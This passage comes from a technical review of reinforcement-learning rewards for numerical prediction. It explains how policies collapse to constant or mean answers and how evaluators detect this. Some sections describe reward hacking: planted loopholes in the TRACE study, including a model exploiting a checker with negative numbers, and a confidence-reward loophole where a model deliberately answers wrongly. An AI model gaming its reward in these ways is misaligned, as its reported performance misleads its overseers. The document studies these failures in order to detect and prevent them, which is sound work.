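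They repeated the training with tolerances from 0.15 to 0.50. On unseen photographs from the same collection, the correlation between predicted and human ratings stayed between 0.918 and 0.933. A model that gave every photograph the same rating could not produce such a correlation. On six other image collections, the correlations varied more, but they did not fall steadily as the tolerance grew.

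A model trained on ratings alone still reached 0.918, so the second task does not explain why the model avoided collapse. The training divided advantages by the standard deviation, as in the human-choice study whose model collapsed to 50%, which shows that this division does not always lead to central answers.

A better explanation is that even the loosest tolerance rewarded using the photograph much more than ignoring it. Suppose the targets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. If a model's ratings are correctly scaled and have a correlation of 0.93 with the targets, its errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. The table compares this model's average reward with that of always answering the mean.

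| Tolerance | Always the mean | Correlation of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model's lead is larger at a tolerance of 0.50 than at 0.15. It would almost disappear at 1.50, which is far looser than any tolerance in the experiment.

Training must also be able to reach the better policy. Suppose a photograph deserves a rating of 3.8 and the policy samples 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.7. With a tolerance of 0.35 or 0.50, only 3.5 and 3.7 earn the reward, so the update raises the rating. If the policy can already tell sharp photographs from blurred ones, it can rate this one higher without also raising its ratings of poor ones. Some of the relevant information is easy to extract, since NIQE, a hand-designed quality formula from 2012, correlates at 0.53 with the human ratings in this collection without learning from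 them. It is still an inference that the starting model could already judge quality to some extent, because the experiment varied the tolerance and not the model's starting skill.

*Q-Insight*'s results rule out a constant answer, but they do not test for milder compression like that in the clock ratings. With a tolerance of 0.50, a policy that could accurately rate a photograph 4.4 can answer 4.0 and still earn the full reward. If it moved every rating a fixed fraction of the way towards the middle, the correlation would not change.

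### Predicting how long a delay will last

It is still unclear whether predictions of transit delays collapse toward central values. Fang and colleagues gave language models the text of a New York service alert and asked for the length of the delay in minutes. They tested a partial-credit reward, a plain tolerance reward and the negative absolute error. The first two were bounded and reached zero at an error of 30 minutes, with partial credit falling linearly. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with some figures converted from published percentage changes.

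| Training reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.431 | 0.637 | 0.807 | 38.5 |
| Negative absolute error | 0.419 | 0.611 | 0.799 | 39.4 |
| Tolerance | 0.385 | 0.548 | 0.772 | 40.6 |

The tolerance reward did worst even on the share of predictions within 30 minutes of the true duration, which is the measure it rewards. A policy trained perfectly on this reward would have done best on that measure, so the weakness is in how well the reward works as a training signal. If every rollout for an alert falls within the 30 minutes, a tolerance reward scores them all equally, while partial credit still gives the closest one the highest reward. The tolerance reward also did worst when Fang and colleagues replaced the training algorithm, DAPO, with GRPO.

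The best constant answer under this tolerance reward is about 30 minutes, because its window covers all delays of up to an hour, but the model did not settle on it. Only 37.6% of the test delays lasted between about 13 and 73 minutes, so always answering "30" would be within 5 minutes for fewer than 37.6% of them, and probably far fewer. The trained model was within 5 minutes for 38.5%.

A collapse onto a smaller number is much harder to rule out. For any constant c, the average absolute error is

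$$E|Y-c| = E[Y]-c+2\,E[\max(c-Y,0)]$$

The constant answer with the lowest average absolute error is the median, 13 minutes. The first two terms, the mean of 42.6 minus the median, come to 29.6. If the delays shorter than 13 minutes average 6 or 7 minutes, the last term adds about 6 or 7, for a total of about 36. By this estimate, always answering "13" would have had a lower average error than any of the trained models in the main comparison, which ranged from 38 to 40.

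The looser accuracy measures support the same conclusion. Always answering "13" would be within 60 minutes for every delay of up to 73 minutes. Nearly half of the delays are shorter than 13 minutes and 37.6% are between 13 and 73 minutes, so this answer would score about 85%, compared with about 87% for the trained models. These estimates combine a mean and median for all the delays with accuracy figures for the test delays alone, so small differences mean little.

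Learning the typical length of a delay could also explain much of the improvement during training. With the prompt that worked best, the untrained models were within 5 minutes for only about 6% to 9% of alerts, and the best trained model reached 47%. But a policy that always answered "8" would be within 5 minutes for every delay from 3 to 13 minutes. That range covers at least half of all delays, minus the share shorter than 3 minutes. Fang and colleagues do not report how much the predictions varied between alerts, so the study does not show whether they collapsed.

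One version of the prompt included a table of typical durations for each kind of incident. For the Qwen model trained with partial credit, the table lowered the average absolute error by 11% and the squared error by 17%. That brought the squared error to about 15,900, below the 17,600 for always answering the overall mean. But the share of predictions within 5 minutes fell by 9%, to 0.39. Fang and colleagues had warned that such a table might anchor the model too strongly. These results are roughly what to expect from a policy that relies on category averages, although the model did more than copy them, since always answering the category mean scored only 0.23.

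The effect of the partial-credit reward's width δ depended on α, the power to which the formula raises the error. With α = 2, widening δ from 10 to 30 minutes reduced accuracy to within 5 minutes by 11%, but with α = 0.5, widening it from 10 to 60 minutes reduced the same measure by less than 1%.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation may explain why. If every rollout in a group earns some credit, δ only scales the differences between their rewards, and the division cancels that scale. Widening δ then matters mainly because it brings larger errors into the comparison. Those errors dominate the update when α = 2, because the formula squares them, and matter much less when α = 0.5, because it takes their square roots.

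### Probabilities and the base rate

For forecasts of yes-or-no events, the natural central answer is the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. A common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens in a share b of cases, always forecasting p earns an expected reward of

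$$E[1-(p-y)^2] = 1-b(1-b)-(p-b)^2$$

The best constant forecast is the base rate, p = b. It earns 0.75 when b is 50%, 0.91 when b is 10%, and 0.98 when b is 2%, so a forecaster that always predicts the base rate earns nearly full reward on rare events. If the inputs hold no further information, the base rate is also the correct forecast.

A base rate between 0 and 1 is the best forecast only on average over many cases. Unlike "10" in the counting task, it is never the best answer to a single case, because each event either happens or doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation can distort that average. Suppose an event happens in one case out of five, and the policy samples forecasts of 10% and 20% for each case. When the event happens, 20% earns 0.17 more. When it doesn't, 10% earns 0.03 more. Over five cases, 20% correctly earns 0.05 more in total.

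With division, the better of the two forecasts in each case gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The 10% forecast is better in four cases out of five, so it now has the higher average advantage. A 5% forecast beats a 10% forecast in the same way, so a policy that cannot tell the cases apart drifts towards 0% instead of the base rate. If the event happens in more than half the cases, the policy drifts towards 100%. This calculation assumes small groups of nearby forecasts, but it shows that a reward designed to encourage honest probabilities can, after division, favour a constant extreme forecast.

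Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on the Brier score and looked for instability. The model's task was to estimate the probability that a transcript of another model's work contained reward hacking. They trained it with GRPO for 588 steps and held out one collection of transcripts, School of Reward Hacks, for testing. The average reward stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8, and they saw no collapse in reward or steady drift towards an extreme solution.

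A drift towards the middle is still possible. Always answering "50%" earns 0.75 under this reward, whatever the true share of hacking, and so would fit the reported range.

Better evidence comes from AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacking transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of 0.5. The trained model's AUROC rose slightly, by 0.018 on the test collection and 0.035 on new transcripts from familiar sources, so the model probably did not collapse completely to a constant answer. But the increases were not statistically significant, and Quan and colleagues did not test directly for movement towards the base rate.

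The test results also included central answers that the model did not give, because the evaluation recorded 50% whenever an output had no readable probability, often because the model ran out of space. This happened for 39% of outputs on the test collection before training and 32.5% after, so part of the small gain may have come from the model giving readable answers more often. During training, unreadable outputs had no effect on the update, so the model could not earn a reward of 0.75 by failing to answer.

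Supervised training on yes-or-no labels produced the opposite problem, overconfidence. Across six collections the model had not seen in training, average AUROC improved from 0.859 to 0.895, but average log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, worsened from 0.550 to 1.373. Always answering "50%" would give a much better log loss of 0.693. The trained detector's average Brier score was 0.190, still better than the 0.25 that always answering "50%" would score.

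A model's stated confidence in its own answers raises the same issue. If a model is right 60% of the time and cannot tell which answers are wrong, it earns its highest possible expected Brier reward, 0.76, by stating 60% every time. It is then also perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Good calibration therefore does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

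A model that states its confidence can also change the base rate by changing how often it is right. If only the accuracy of its stated confidence were rewarded, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0%, and earn the full reward. The agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* similarly chose situations that were easy to predict. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this loophole. A model that gives an answer with probability q of being right, and states that probability, then earns an expected total of 1 + q². This total rises with q, so the model gains by answering correctly. However, a model that cannot judge its own answers will still state its average accuracy.

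### Flat forecasts of time series

A similar problem occurs within a single time-series forecast. When a model predicts a sequence of values, such as tomorrow's hourly electricity demand, a flat line at the expected average can have a lower squared error than a realistic curve with its peaks at the wrong times.

When the average level and height of a smooth daily wave are known, a forecast with the right shape can still run early or late. If it is off by an angle θ, where 360 degrees is a full day, its average squared error is A²(1 − cos θ), with A the height of the wave above its average. A flat line at the average level has an error of A²/2, so the curve is better only if θ is below 60 degrees, a timing error of less than four hours. If the timing is completely unknown, the curve's expected error is twice that of the flat line.

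Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *TimeRFT* that rewarding accuracy alone can encourage flat forecasts. They trained forecasting models with GRPO and added one reward for short-term variability and another for the pattern of frequencies in the whole series. The accuracy reward is e^(−m), where m is the average squared error after scaling the series to a standard deviation of 1. The variability reward converts the values in each short stretch of the forecast and of the true series into shares that add up to 1, with larger values receiving larger shares. The reward falls as the two sets of shares differ more.

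If a stretch of the true series alternates between one standard deviation above its mean and one below, the published formulas would give four possible forecasts the following rewards.

| Forecast | Accuracy reward | Variability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Right timing, half the height | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Flat at the mean | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Full height, opposite timing | 0.02 | 0.22 |

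Both rewards rank the flat forecast above one that varies by the right amount at the wrong times. So despite its name, the variability reward doesn't move a model away from the flat forecast if the model can't predict the timing at all. It helps mainly once the model can predict some of the movement. Rewarding the amount of variation alone would favour forecasts that vary more, but random noise could then earn the reward.

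The weights limit the effect further. Accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and variability 0.1, so in this example the variability term lowers the flat forecast's reward by only about 0.035 compared with an exact forecast. The frequency reward enters only through a combined term with a weight of 0.01.

When both used all the training data, *TimeRFT* had 2% to 11% lower squared error than plain GRPO on all eight datasets. But plain GRPO lacked *TimeRFT*'s selection of training examples, so the added rewards may account for only part of the gain. Li and colleagues also report that replacing the variability reward with simpler ones made forecasts less accurate.

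These results don't show whether plain GRPO produced flat forecasts. The evaluation averaged 100 sampled forecasts for each test case before measuring the error. That average can be nearly flat even if every sample has realistic peaks, because averaging smooths out peaks that occur at different times. A direct test would compare the variation within individual forecasts with the variation in the true series.

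Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward turning points more directly. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Cast-R1, analyses a series, calls one of four forecasting programs, and revises the resulting forecast. Its reward combines overall accuracy, accuracy on the seasonal pattern and the trend, and the share of peaks and troughs that the forecast matches. A flat line has no distinct peaks or troughs, so it should score badly on the last part.

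The accuracy part also penalises a mistimed curve less severely than *TimeRFT*'s accuracy reward does. It converts a squared error e into a score of 1/(1 + ln(1 + e)), which is 0.59 for an error of 1 and 0.38 for an error of 4, compared with 0.37 and 0.02 in *TimeRFT*. Credit for peaks can therefore more easily outweigh the loss from mistiming, depending on the weights.

Tao and colleagues' Cast-R1 had the lowest squared error of 16 methods on nine of ten datasets, but the error scores do not measure how flat its forecasts are. Parts of its design unrelated to the reward may make flat forecasts less likely. The model first learned from 1,200 examples produced by a larger model, and it revises a specialised program's forecast instead of making one from scratch.

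## How to detect answers that ignore the input

Average accuracy rarely shows whether a policy used its input, so the transit-delay and time-series studies leave that question open. An evaluator who keeps the policy's answers alongside the correct ones can answer much of that question with a few quick calculations. Some doubts can be resolved only by changing the input and running the model again.

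### Start with the best constant

The evaluator should first work out what the best constant answer would earn on the same inputs and under the same reward as the policy. If no formula gives this constant, a short program can try every plausible answer on the training data and keep the best. The evaluator should then score that answer on the test data, because a constant chosen on the test data has an unfair advantage.

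A constant-answer baseline should use a constant that suits the error measure. *PushupBench* reports an average absolute error of 8.5 repetitions for always answering "10" and 9.2 for always answering "17". Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed by an average of 9.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 9.7, so neither beat "10". The median minimises average absolute error, so it should do at least as well as "10", but the paper does not list it.

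Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend the same standard for weather forecasts in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A system should beat the best score that any unskilled forecast could get, because a system that beats random forecasts may still fail to beat a constant forecast.

Sometimes even the best constant is too easy to beat. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* examines forecasts of average European summer temperature. The forecasts had an error score of 0.138 kelvin, against 0.22 for a forecast that never changed and 0.18 for a rule based only on the previous summer. About half of their apparent advantage over the constant therefore came from a pattern that a simple rule could pick up. For push-ups, a comparable rule would guess the count from the length of the clip.

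Some rewards include a comparison with a constant answer. *MOLRGEN* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026) scores predictions of molecular properties as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the training labels. Always answering the mean earns about 0, so a training curve that stays near 0 is an immediate warning that the policy may be ignoring the input.

### Look at the answers themselves

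On a plot of predictions against targets, a perfect policy produces a diagonal line, and a policy that always gives the same answer produces a horizontal one. In *PushupBench*'s plots, Gemini 3 Flash's answers lie close to the diagonal, while the untrained Qwen model's answers cluster around 10 whatever the true count. A plot can also reveal a partial failure, such as a policy that counts correctly up to 12 but answers "10" for anything higher.

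During training, the simplest warning sign is a high share for the most common answer, compared with how often that answer is correct. Li's team logged the percentage of "10"s throughout their comparison of rewards. A perfect counter would have answered "10" on 10.6% of the first training set, so a share of 11% is no cause for concern, but 99% is. A policy that collapses to picking at random among 9, 10 and 11 would give no single answer much more than a third of the time, so it helps to track the share of answers within a narrow band as well.

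Li's team took their final checkpoint where the training reward levelled off. A plateau doesn't show that a policy uses its input, because the reward of a collapsed policy levels off too.

Next, the evaluator should report errors separately for low, middle and high targets. In the early push-up run, the model gave the exact count 15.6% of the time without help from on-screen text, but it failed almost completely on clips with more than ten repetitions, which the overall rate did not show.

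Errors that are too high for low targets and too low for high ones can indicate a constant answer, but a policy that correctly shrinks noisy readings towards the mean produces the same pattern. If the mean count is 15 and the policy correctly moves each reading halfway towards it, its answers on clips with 25 repetitions will average 20, which looks like a fault. But if the counts and reading errors are normally distributed, the clips on which it answers 20 do average 20 repetitions. Grouping cases by the policy's answer instead of by the target therefore distinguishes appropriate shrinkage from excessive shrinkage.

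### Five sets of answers to the same targets

The table compares five sets of answers for hypothetical targets of 4, 10 and 16. The variance ratio is the variance of the answers divided by the variance of the targets. The slope is the slope of the line that best predicts the target from the answer.

| Answers | R² | Correlation | Variance ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |
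| 7, 10, 13 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 7, 7, 16 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10, 16, 22 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13, 4, 13 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, gives the same results as ordinary correlation here.

The answers 7, 10 and 13 put the targets in the right order but are only half as far from the mean as they should be. The slope of 2 means that doubling each answer's distance from 10 would correct them. The answers 7, 7 and 16 come from a policy that recognises the highest target but cannot tell the other two apart, so it gives their average. These answers have the same R², but their slope is 1 and no rescaling would improve them.

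An identity shows what R² combines. Write ρ for the correlation, s for the standard deviation of the answers divided by that of the targets, and b for the average error divided by the standard deviation of the targets. Then

$$R^2=\rho^2-(\rho-s)^2-b^2$$

The second term is the amount R² falls because the answers have the wrong spread, and the third is the amount it falls because of bias. The answers 10, 16 and 22 are perfectly correlated with the targets, but each is 6 too high, so bias alone brings their R² below that of a constant. A low R² therefore doesn't prove that a policy ignored its input.

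Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores bias and scale. A policy that answered 9.9, 10 and 10.1 would have a correlation of 1 even though its answers are almost constant. The variance ratio would detect that policy but not the last row of the table, where the answers vary a lot without following the targets.

The right variance ratio depends on the correlation ρ between the policy's answers and the targets. The slope equals ρ/s, where s is the square root of the variance ratio, so the slope is 1 when the variance ratio equals ρ². If the correlation is 0.7, the variance ratio should be about 0.5.

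The slope test also determines how far a noisy policy should shrink its answers. If the reading errors have the same variance as the targets, the raw readings have a slope of 0.5, which means they are too extreme. Moving them halfway to the mean gives a slope of 1, and moving them three quarters of the way gives 2. Medical statisticians use the same test for predicted risks. *Calibration* explains that the target slope is 1 and that a higher slope suggests the estimates are too moderate.

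Answers can be biased even when the slope is 1, as the table shows. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope had explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. The slope is also unreliable when the answers barely vary. With 446 clips and a standard deviation of 15 for the targets and 0.5 for the answers, the slope's standard error would be about 1.4, too large to distinguish 1 from 2.

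One extreme target can make several measures look good at once. On the seven clips with 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 45 repetitions, a policy that counts the longest clip correctly but answers "10" for all the others gets a correlation of 0.95 and an R² of 0.88. Its rank correlation is only 0.62, because ranking ignores the size of the gap between 20 and 45.

Missing answers can also distort the measures if a model answers only the easy cases. Formont and colleagues adjust the correlation by adding 1, multiplying by the share of valid answers, and subtracting 1 again. A correlation of 0.5 with 60% valid answers becomes −0.1. The adjustment stops a model from gaining by skipping cases, but it also combines weak correlation and missing answers in one number, so the share of valid answers should be reported separately.

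### A measure chosen to expose answers near the mean

In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025) added a second measure because a model can lower its squared error by avoiding extreme predictions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a flawed mathematical solution and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far through it the first error occurs. They trained NeoBERT, a 250-million-parameter text model, and compared it with two prompted language models from 2025. The table converts the models' squared errors to R².

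| Model | R² | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| NeoBERT, trained | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.22 | 0.69 |

By R², NeoBERT beats GPT-4.1. But a plot of NeoBERT's predictions shows them packed into a narrow range, and the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is close to zero. In the symbols used above,

$$\mathrm{CCC}=\frac{2\rho s}{1+s^2+b^2}$$

One score for detecting answers that ignore the input is one minus the ratio of the actual squared error to the squared error expected after shuffling the answers among the inputs. A policy that always gives the same answer scores 0, because shuffling doesn't change its error. The same comparison works with any reward. An evaluator can shuffle the saved answers, score them again, and measure how much the reward drops.

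When a paper reports both R² and CCC, a reader can estimate the spread of the predictions, because (1 − R²)/(1 − CCC) equals 1 + s² + b², where s² is the variance of the predictions and b² is the squared difference between the mean prediction and the mean target, both divided by the variance of the targets. For NeoBERT the ratio is about 1.07, so its predictions had at most about 7% of the variance of the targets. NeoBERT collapsed even though its training loss included the CCC.

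Tchuindjo and Khattab also trained a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, with GRPO for 50 steps. The model rated, from 0 to 1, how well a response followed its instructions, and its reward was one minus the absolute error. Compared with the same model under a basic prompt, the CCC rose from 0.32 to 0.37, while R² fell from −0.18 to −0.51. By the same calculation, s² + b² rose from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the ratings spread out or shifted rather than shrinking to the mean. A shift would be unsurprising, because absolute error favours the median and the targets cluster at the ends of the scale.

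The CCC is biased towards answers that vary as much as the targets. If a policy's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the targets, shrinking them properly towards the mean gives an R² of 0.25 and a CCC of 0.40. Stretching them to the full variance raises the CCC to 0.50 but lowers R² to 0. The CCC is therefore good for detecting a collapse, but it can penalise a policy for shrinking its answers by the right amount.

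### Scores that give every constant zero

Weather forecasters faced the same problem with rare events. Suppose storms strike on 20 days out of 1,000. A forecaster who never predicts a storm is right on 98% of days. A forecaster who predicts 15 of the storms and gives 30 false alarms is far more useful, but is right on only 96.5% of days.

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy proposed that a score for yes-or-no forecasts should give every constant or random forecaster the same expected value, usually zero. They called such scores equitable. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability Revisited* that a score without this property will sometimes rank a random forecaster above a skilled one. Such a score can even reward the skilled forecaster for ignoring the evidence and guessing.

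Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives, with weights that could depend only on how common the event is. Apart from rescaled versions, only the Peirce skill score meets both requirements:

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{events}}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{non-events}}$$

The useful storm forecaster scores 15/20 − 30/980, or about 0.72. Always forecasting a storm and never forecasting one both score 0.

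An evaluator can apply this score to numerical answers by choosing a threshold. With targets of 4, 10 and 16, a policy that always answers 10 scores 0 at every threshold that separates the targets. The compressed answers 7, 10 and 13 score 1 at a threshold of 8, but 0 at a threshold of 14, because all three are below it. Using several thresholds shows where on the scale a policy stops distinguishing between inputs.

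A score can be called "equitable" and still give random forecasts an expected value other than zero. Hogan and colleagues show that the widely used "equitable threat score" gives them a slightly positive expected value, which falls below 0.01 only with more than about 30 cases. Two other scores are much further from zero, averaging about −0.5 for 1,000 random forecasts that predict an event at its true rate of 2%. Evaluators should therefore score constant and random answers before treating zero as "no skill". Hogan and colleagues also argue that the weighted-sum requirement is unnecessary, and dropping it allows other scores to be equitable.

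For probability forecasts, equitability conflicts with honesty. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. Someone who knows only that an event happens 30% of the time must therefore do better by stating 30% than 60%, but an equitable score would give both constants the same expected result. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a score that averages separate results for each forecast cannot be both proper and equitable. They consider honesty more important, so they compare forecasts with the best constant instead.

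### Calibrated but uninformative

Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score makes that comparison more informative. It groups cases by the stated probability and divides the average score, where lower is better, into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, b. Uncertainty equals b(1 − b).

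Suppose an event happens in 80% of one half of the cases and 20% of the other half, so the uncertainty is 0.25.

| Forecasts for the two halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The base-rate forecaster in the first row is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution. The timid forecaster in the second row and the overconfident one in the last have the same Brier score, and both could match the third row by adjusting their stated probabilities.

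Siegert derives the split between calibration error and resolution from this kind of adjustment. The calibration error is how much the score improves when each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed for it. The resolution is how much better the adjusted forecasts score than the base rate. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair calibration but not resolution. A model that always states the base rate therefore needs better inputs or more learning, while one whose forecasts track the input but stay too close to the base rate may need only a formula applied to its outputs.

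The split needs enough cases in each group. If every stated probability occurs only once, each group's frequency is either 0 or 1, and resolution looks perfect even for random forecasts. Evaluators usually avoid this by sorting the probabilities into a few ranges.

### Change the input

All these calculations measure whether answers vary with the targets, not what the policy used to produce them. In early experiments, Li's team gave their model exactly two frames per repetition, and it learned to answer half the number of frames. The training reward rose steadily, but benchmark performance did not improve. On the training clips, such answers would follow the true count almost perfectly and pass every statistical test.

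A direct test is to swap in a clip with a different count while keeping the prompt and the number of frames the same. If both clips are clear and the answer does not change, the policy is not using the movement. If the answer does change, the policy may be following the length of the clip or a counter on the screen, so each swap should change only one thing.

Blanking the input is easier than swapping in a different real clip, and it shows the policy's default answer. But it is weaker evidence, because a model may treat a black screen as a special case and refuse to answer. Neither test can show whether a central answer was justified on a blurred clip, where even a good policy should change its answer very little.

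### Cut the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that looks for reward hacking in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against cutoff point. A model that exploits a loophole should need little reasoning to earn the reward, so its curve rises early and its score is high. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

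The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. They confirmed that a model was exploiting the disguised answer by inserting a wrong one and seeing whether the model then failed. This reverses the logic of the clip swap, because in the planted-answer test an answer that changes with the hint is suspicious.

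Experiments compared the F1 scores of TRACE and a larger language model that read the full reasoning. F1 is high only when a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. In a test on one 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only part of the training data contained a loophole.

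Wang and colleagues did not test constant or central answers. The closest case was the checker that accepted negative numbers, because always answering "−1" would have earned full reward. The model they describe instead kept its usual reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the result.

Partial credit would probably defeat TRACE in its current form. Under the proportional counting reward, a model that always answers "10" earns about 0.65 wherever its reasoning is cut off, so its TRACE score is about 0.65. Suppose another model does count, but answers "10" if interrupted before the last fifth of its reasoning, when it reaches the right count. It earns about 0.65 for the first four fifths and 1 for the rest, which gives it a score of about 0.72 and makes it look more suspicious than the model that always answers "10".

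The threshold is also a problem because the push-up model favoured 10 before training, and the researchers warn that TRACE is less sensitive when the starting model already hacks. They also found that models rely less on written reasoning when they can guess the answer from a few options. One small model stopped writing any, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut.

A version better suited to numerical tasks would measure how much the reward rises between the first cut and the last. The rise is zero for a constant answer, but it could also be zero for a policy that works out the count before it starts writing, so the evaluator would still have to swap the clip.

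## Rewards that make averaging unprofitable

One obvious repair is to subtract what a constant answer would have earned on the same input. If the reward for every answer to a push-up clip drops by whatever "10" earns on that clip, always answering "10" earns exactly zero. Under GRPO, however, this changes nothing. Write b for the constant's reward on one input. Subtracting b from every rollout also lowers the group's average by b, so

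$$(r_i-b)-(\bar r-b)=r_i-\bar r$$

The subtraction also leaves the standard deviation of the rewards unchanged, so the advantages are the same as before, whether or not they are divided by it. For the clip of 12 repetitions, the answers 10, 11, 15 and 30 now earn 0, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.83. The zero reward for "10" is 0.21 above the group's average, so the update still makes "10" more likely.

Other policy-gradient methods behave the same way on average, because a reward term that doesn't depend on the sampled answer doesn't change the expected update. Rescaling the reward doesn't help either, as Park and colleagues point out, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

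Cutting the subtracted reward off at zero does change the update, but it lets a different constant answer earn reward. On the seven clips with 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 45 repetitions, always answering "10" would earn nothing and a perfect counter would average 0.28. Always answering "45" would average 0.11, because it beats "10" by a wide margin on the clip with 45 repetitions. The two clips with ten repetitions would give no reward, since no answer can beat "10" there.

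To make averaging unprofitable, designers have to change the shape of the reward or compare something other than single answers to one input.

### Narrowing the tolerance

A tighter tolerance lowers the reward for a constant prediction, but it also leaves an early policy with few successes to learn from. Designers could start with a wide tolerance and narrow it as the policy improves. The tolerance that best separates a solver from a constant prediction falls from about 0.95σ for a weak solver to 0.22σ for a strong one, where σ is the standard deviation of the targets. Support for this schedule comes from a calculation rather than a training result.

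Narrowing the tolerance cannot help a policy that has already collapsed, because identical rollouts earn identical rewards at any tolerance. Narrowing it too fast also removes the training signal. At a tolerance of 0.1σ, a solver whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5σ succeeds only 16% of the time, and about a quarter of its groups of eight rollouts contain no success.

The best constant answer for the seven clips also changes as the tolerance narrows, from 14 to 11 to 10. A policy that ignored its input would tend to follow these values, so answers that shift together on every clip would be a warning sign.

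Some rewards combine a tolerance with partial credit. Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking*, trained vision-language models to estimate ages from faces, among other tasks. An answer outside the tolerance δ earns nothing, and an answer inside it with an error of e earns

$$\left(1-\frac{|e|}{2\delta}\right)^2$$

The graded reward is 1 for a perfect answer and 0.25 at the edge of the tolerance. When the tolerance is half the targets' spread, a constant earns about 0.23, and a solver whose errors have half that spread earns 0.42. Under a plain tolerance of the same width, the constant earns 0.38 and the solver 0.68. The solver earns about 1.8 times as much as the constant in both cases, so grading hardly changes the incentive to use the input. It helps by ranking answers within the tolerance, which a plain tolerance treats as equal.

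With this reward alone, a 3-billion-parameter model's average error on ages fell from 6.95 years to 4.34. But a gate can discard useful differences among answers outside it, as the stepped counting reward did on long clips.

### Clicks that must hit the target

Screen-clicking tasks have a natural gate, because a click either lands on the right button or misses it. Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, give a click inside the target a reward of

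$$1+e^{-Cd^2}$$

and a click outside it nothing. Here d is 0 at the centre of the target and 1 at its edge, and C sets how quickly the bonus for accuracy fades.

If buttons are a tenth as wide and a twentieth as high as the screen, and are equally likely to appear anywhere on it, a policy that always clicks the middle hits about 0.6% of them. Its average reward is at most about 0.01 out of 2, compared with about 0.62 out of 1 under the reward of one minus distance.

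The drawback of these rewards is that their signal is sparse. Lian and colleagues counted how often all the rollouts for a training example missed. In the first pass through the data, only 61.8% of training steps succeeded at the first attempt. Each step contained two examples, so the model would have learned nothing from between 19.1% and 38.2% of examples.

To remedy this, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot after a complete miss and let the model try again on the smaller image. They warn that the model would learn to click the middle of the image if every crop centered the target, so they slide a window across the screenshot and pick at random among the positions that contain the whole target.

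Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, take the opposite approach and give credit for near misses. They object that a hit-or-miss reward treats a click one pixel outside a button like a click on the far side of the screen. Their model predicts a box around the target, and the reward for its centre is

$$\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]$$

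where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical errors. The widths σₓ and σᵧ are half the target's own width and height. Moving sideways from the centre, the reward is 0.61 at the edge of the target, 0.14 one full width from the centre, and 0.0003 two widths away.

Tying the credit to the size of the target keeps a central click unprofitable. With the same small buttons, a central click earns about 0.01 on average. It earns nearly full reward on a panel that fills most of the screen, but there it is also correct. Dividing by the standard deviation probably makes the reward useful farther from the target, because it can turn small differences in reward between distant misses into full-sized advantages.

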